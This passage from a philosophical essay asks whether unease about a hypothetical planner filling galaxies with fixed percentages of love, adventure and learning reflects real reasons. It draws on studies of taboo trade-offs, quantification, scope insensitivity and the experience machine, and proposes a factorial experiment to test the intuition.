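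The weights proposal doesn't obviously break this taboo, since nobody in it pays for love with money. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) lists love, honor and justice among the values that many people call absolute. Few people would call adventure absolute, so a planner that gives up some love for more adventure may still seem like Robert buying the scanner. If people thought both goods were sacred, they might respect the planner for thinking hard. Tetlock also reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. That makes the original outrage look unreliable, although a new description can also include relevant facts that people had overlooked, such as the other patients the million dollars would help.

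The outrage also varies with politics. In another of the experiments from 2000, students from campus political groups judged sales of things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were all outraged, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, were hardly annoyed. The scores fit both a debunker's claim that the libertarians were free of a taboo and a critic's claim that their ideology had dulled a sound reaction.

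### Counting shapes, steps and pages

Numbers might also make a good thing feel worse to the person enjoying it. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) had 105 students colour in shapes for ten minutes. Those who saw a running count coloured more shapes than the others (8.68 against 6.91), but they coloured less creatively and enjoyed it less (4.63 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). The difference in enjoyment just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062), but it was significant in a follow-up with 160 people, in which the comparison group saw a changing letter instead of a count.

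In a later experiment, 50 students who had accepted the offer of a pedometer enjoyed walking less than 41 students whose pedometers were taped shut. Then 310 students read a book for eight minutes. Showing them how many pages they had read lowered their enjoyment from 5.97 to 5.19. But when Etkin first told them that reading is useful and educational, the page count made no significant difference. Etkin concludes that counting draws attention to output, which makes an enjoyable activity feel like work.

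Other research is more favourable to counting. *Living by the numbers*, a study with 331 respondents, found that tracking themselves raised people's expected motivation to get fit or cut their carbon footprint. People pursue those goals for the results, so this is compatible with Etkin's findings. Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important and prefer not to track behaviour they consider private. Love is both, so it is hard to guess how people would feel about tracking it.

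None of these experiments measured love, but someone who reads "love 50%" may start to think of love as output, which could explain part of the coldness. If only the planner sees the numbers, that part of the feeling isn't evidence about what the world would be like. But if the inhabitants can see their own love scores, they may enjoy love less, which is a real drawback.

### Two hundred thousand birds

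The weights proposal concerns a whole universe, and people's feelings often don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in shopping malls what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups read that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by only a tenth. A common explanation is that people picture one exhausted, oil-covered bird and base their answer on that image.

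If something similar happens here, a person will feel much the same when she imagines two identical romances as when she imagines a trillion, and she won't feel how much good a trillion happy lives contain. MacAskill still preferred Variety after allowing for hedging and for the usefulness of new experiences, but his preference could be insensitive to scale.

The bird result may not be typical. The economist Richard Carson argues in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that everyone accepts that surveys can produce such results, and that the dispute is over whether they are general. Carson found more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people, although critics had claimed there were few apart from those by Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

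A flat response also doesn't have to be a mistake. Someone may want a species to survive and care much less about additional birds once it is safe. We can call her answer an error only if we assume that each bird counts as much as the last, and that assumption is in dispute for copied lives. The study therefore can't show that copies are worth more than they seem. The flat response is more troubling if we think about the birds' suffering, since the two-thousandth bird to die in the oil suffers as much as the first.

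### Already in the machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports that 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality when given Nozick's scenario. Many philosophers took reactions like this to show that people value more than how life feels from the inside.

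Felipe De Brigard suspected in 2010 that people were merely attached to the lives they already had, so he reversed the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and asks whether you want to leave. 54% of students chose to leave when told nothing about what real life would be like, 50% when told they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when told they would be in a maximum-security prison. Each version had only 24 students, so the margin of error on the 54% is about 20 points either way.

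Many people prefer to leave things as they are. Xiao, Lam and colleagues, in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four classic tests of this tendency in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 participants, and found strong support in three. It remains uncertain how much the tendency explains people's responses to Nozick's experience machine. In Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, the share who favoured the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in a scenario designed to be as free of bias as possible than in Nozick's. Removing distractions accounts for 16 of those points, and choosing for a stranger instead of yourself accounts for 12. The last 12 come from making the stranger someone who has already spent half his life in the machine, so that neither option is the status quo. In the 2011 round, this last change raised the share from 48% of 93 people to 60%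 of 124, a borderline result (p = 0.051) even on the more lenient form of the test.

Some of what looks like attachment to the status quo may be attachment to other people. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everybody they know. Weijers later asked 140 Americans about a machine like Nozick's, and 42% said they should accept a place in it. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and 68% of them said they would accept. Not wanting to lose your friends is a reason, not a bias. But De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine.

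Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that the machine in Weijers's least biased scenario also offered a much more enjoyable life, so someone could value reality and still choose the machine for the extra pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. The flaw seems less serious because participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference.

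A harder problem is that choosing reality in Rowland's version requires no sacrifice, so even a faint suspicion that reality matters is a reason to choose it. The same problem arises when someone compares Variety with Homogeneity at equal levels of welfare. Choosing Variety shows that she values variety, but perhaps only very little.

Participants may also fail to imagine the case they are given. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2018 study by Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the other people who did, had ignored some of the story's conditions or imagined extra ones. One philosopher answered that he couldn't ignore his husband and son. Readers of the weights proposal may likewise picture the planner melting down their own street for materials, even after being told that it will use only empty galaxies.

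### Shudders and reasons

Peter Singer thinks we should distrust a large class of moral intuitions. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he discusses Joshua Greene's brain scans of people thinking about runaway trolleys. Most people would throw a switch to divert a trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks evolution explains the difference. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, so we recoil from pushing the man but have no special feeling about throwing a switch. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. He would set the recoil aside and keep the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, which he thinks comes from reason.

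On this view, we should expect our feelings about filling galaxies to be poor guides, since nobody's ancestors had to choose between galaxies. But the same is true of the feeling that the trillionth happy life must count as much as the first. People learn to add by counting things like coins and sheep, and the habit may not work for love affairs. Singer recognises that debunking could lead to scepticism about all moral judgements, and hopes to separate the ones that have a rational basis. Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans add no support to such arguments. The arguments depend on the judgement that killing at close range is no worse than killing from a distance, which is also an intuition. If Berker is right, a debunker can't use the history of our feelings to avoid arguing about which features of the 50/30/20 world matter.

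Leon Kass wrote "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997) to oppose human cloning, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. He called repugnance, in crucial cases, "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it." He asked whether anyone could fully justify their horror at eating human flesh or at father-daughter incest, even with consent, and denied that failing to do so makes the horror suspect. His essay is relevant to copying because he said people recoil from the mass production of human look-alikes, among other things.

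Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. So he needed a way to tell wise repugnance from foolish. Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), argues that disgust is a bad guide because people have often directed it at groups such as Jews, women and gay men, whom they imagined as contaminating. She trusts indignation more, because it responds to harm, and an angry person can say what the harm is and let others judge. This seems a better standard than Kass's, though people shouldn't need to have their reasons ready immediately.

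In a story by Jonathan Haidt, which Singer also uses, an adult brother and sister named Julie and Mark sleep together once, in secret, using contraception. People condemn them, and keep condemning them after running out of reasons. But Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many participants didn't believe the act was as harmless as described. These people did have a reason, but they had been told to ignore it. Likewise, someone who can't say what is missing from the 50/30/20 world may not believe that the list of values is complete.

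### Four changes to the same world

Changing one feature of the world at a time can show whether there is a reason behind the bad feeling. The features to change are the percentages, the copying of a few lives, the inhabitants' lack of say in the plan, and the closed list of values.

Suppose the planner still aims at 50/30/20, but no two romances or voyages are alike. A person who now feels content was objecting to the copying. If she feels as uneasy as before, copying can't be the whole explanation, and she may dislike the percentages or the planner's control.

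Suppose, in the reverse case, that the planner copies without using numbers. It never weighs love against adventure, but finds one life beautiful, perhaps that of a beekeeper who sails in the winters, and fills the galaxies with copies of her. If the unease disappears, the percentages caused it, either because they broke a taboo or because the person who felt uneasy thinks no number could be right. Describing the original mixture in words, as "mostly love, a good deal of adventure and some learning", would help to separate these explanations. The words should remove much of the shock of the numbers, but the planner would still be comparing goods that may share no scale.

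The free-choice version removes only the planner's control. The final world matches the original exactly, but the inhabitants produced it by their own decisions. Someone who is content with it can still say that the original world was worse, if she thinks a world's value depends partly on how it came about. This version requires billions of people to choose identical lives by coincidence, which is hard to imagine, and people may reject it for that reason alone.

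The open-list version tests the objection to closing the list. It keeps the planner, the percentages and the copies, but lets the inhabitants add goods and change the weights. Readers will assume that the inhabitants soon replace the copies with something better unless the case also specifies that they review the list every century for a million years and never change it. A reader who is content with that world cares that people could have corrected the list, while a reader who is content only if they do correct it thinks this particular list is wrong.

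Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The closest work is Weijers's on the experience machine and some research that *Tetlock and Taboo* describes. In that research, about 90% of the people surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoptions. The idea was to ask for their reasons, then change the proposal and see whether they still opposed it.

A good design would show each person one version of the world, with 16 versions covering every combination of the features. Changing a feature in only one setting would risk what Kagan called the additive fallacy, which is to assume that a feature has the same effect in every setting. Copying, for example, might bother people only when a planner imposes it. Participants would say whether the world lacks anything of value, with "nothing" as a possible answer, and explain why. They would also restate the conditions, so that researchers could identify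 those who had pictured a different world. They would then say how much welfare they would give up to change the feature that bothered them, because a preference stated without giving anything up may be very weak.

Suppose 60% of people recoil, and removing a feature lowers that to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, researchers would need about 340 participants, or 85 for each version, compared with De Brigard's 24. They would need about four times that total to detect an effect of the same size from combining two features.

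The result would show which feature causes the feeling, but not whether the feature is bad. To make an argument, the person has to state a principle that would justify her reaction and test it on other cases, much as Johannes compared Jason's judgements in 2022. If her unease stops only when the inhabitants choose their world, she might propose that a universe is worse when nobody in it had a say in which goods it contains. But nobody had a say in ours either, since our capacities for love and adventure evolved. She could answer that people were still able to change what they did with those capacities.
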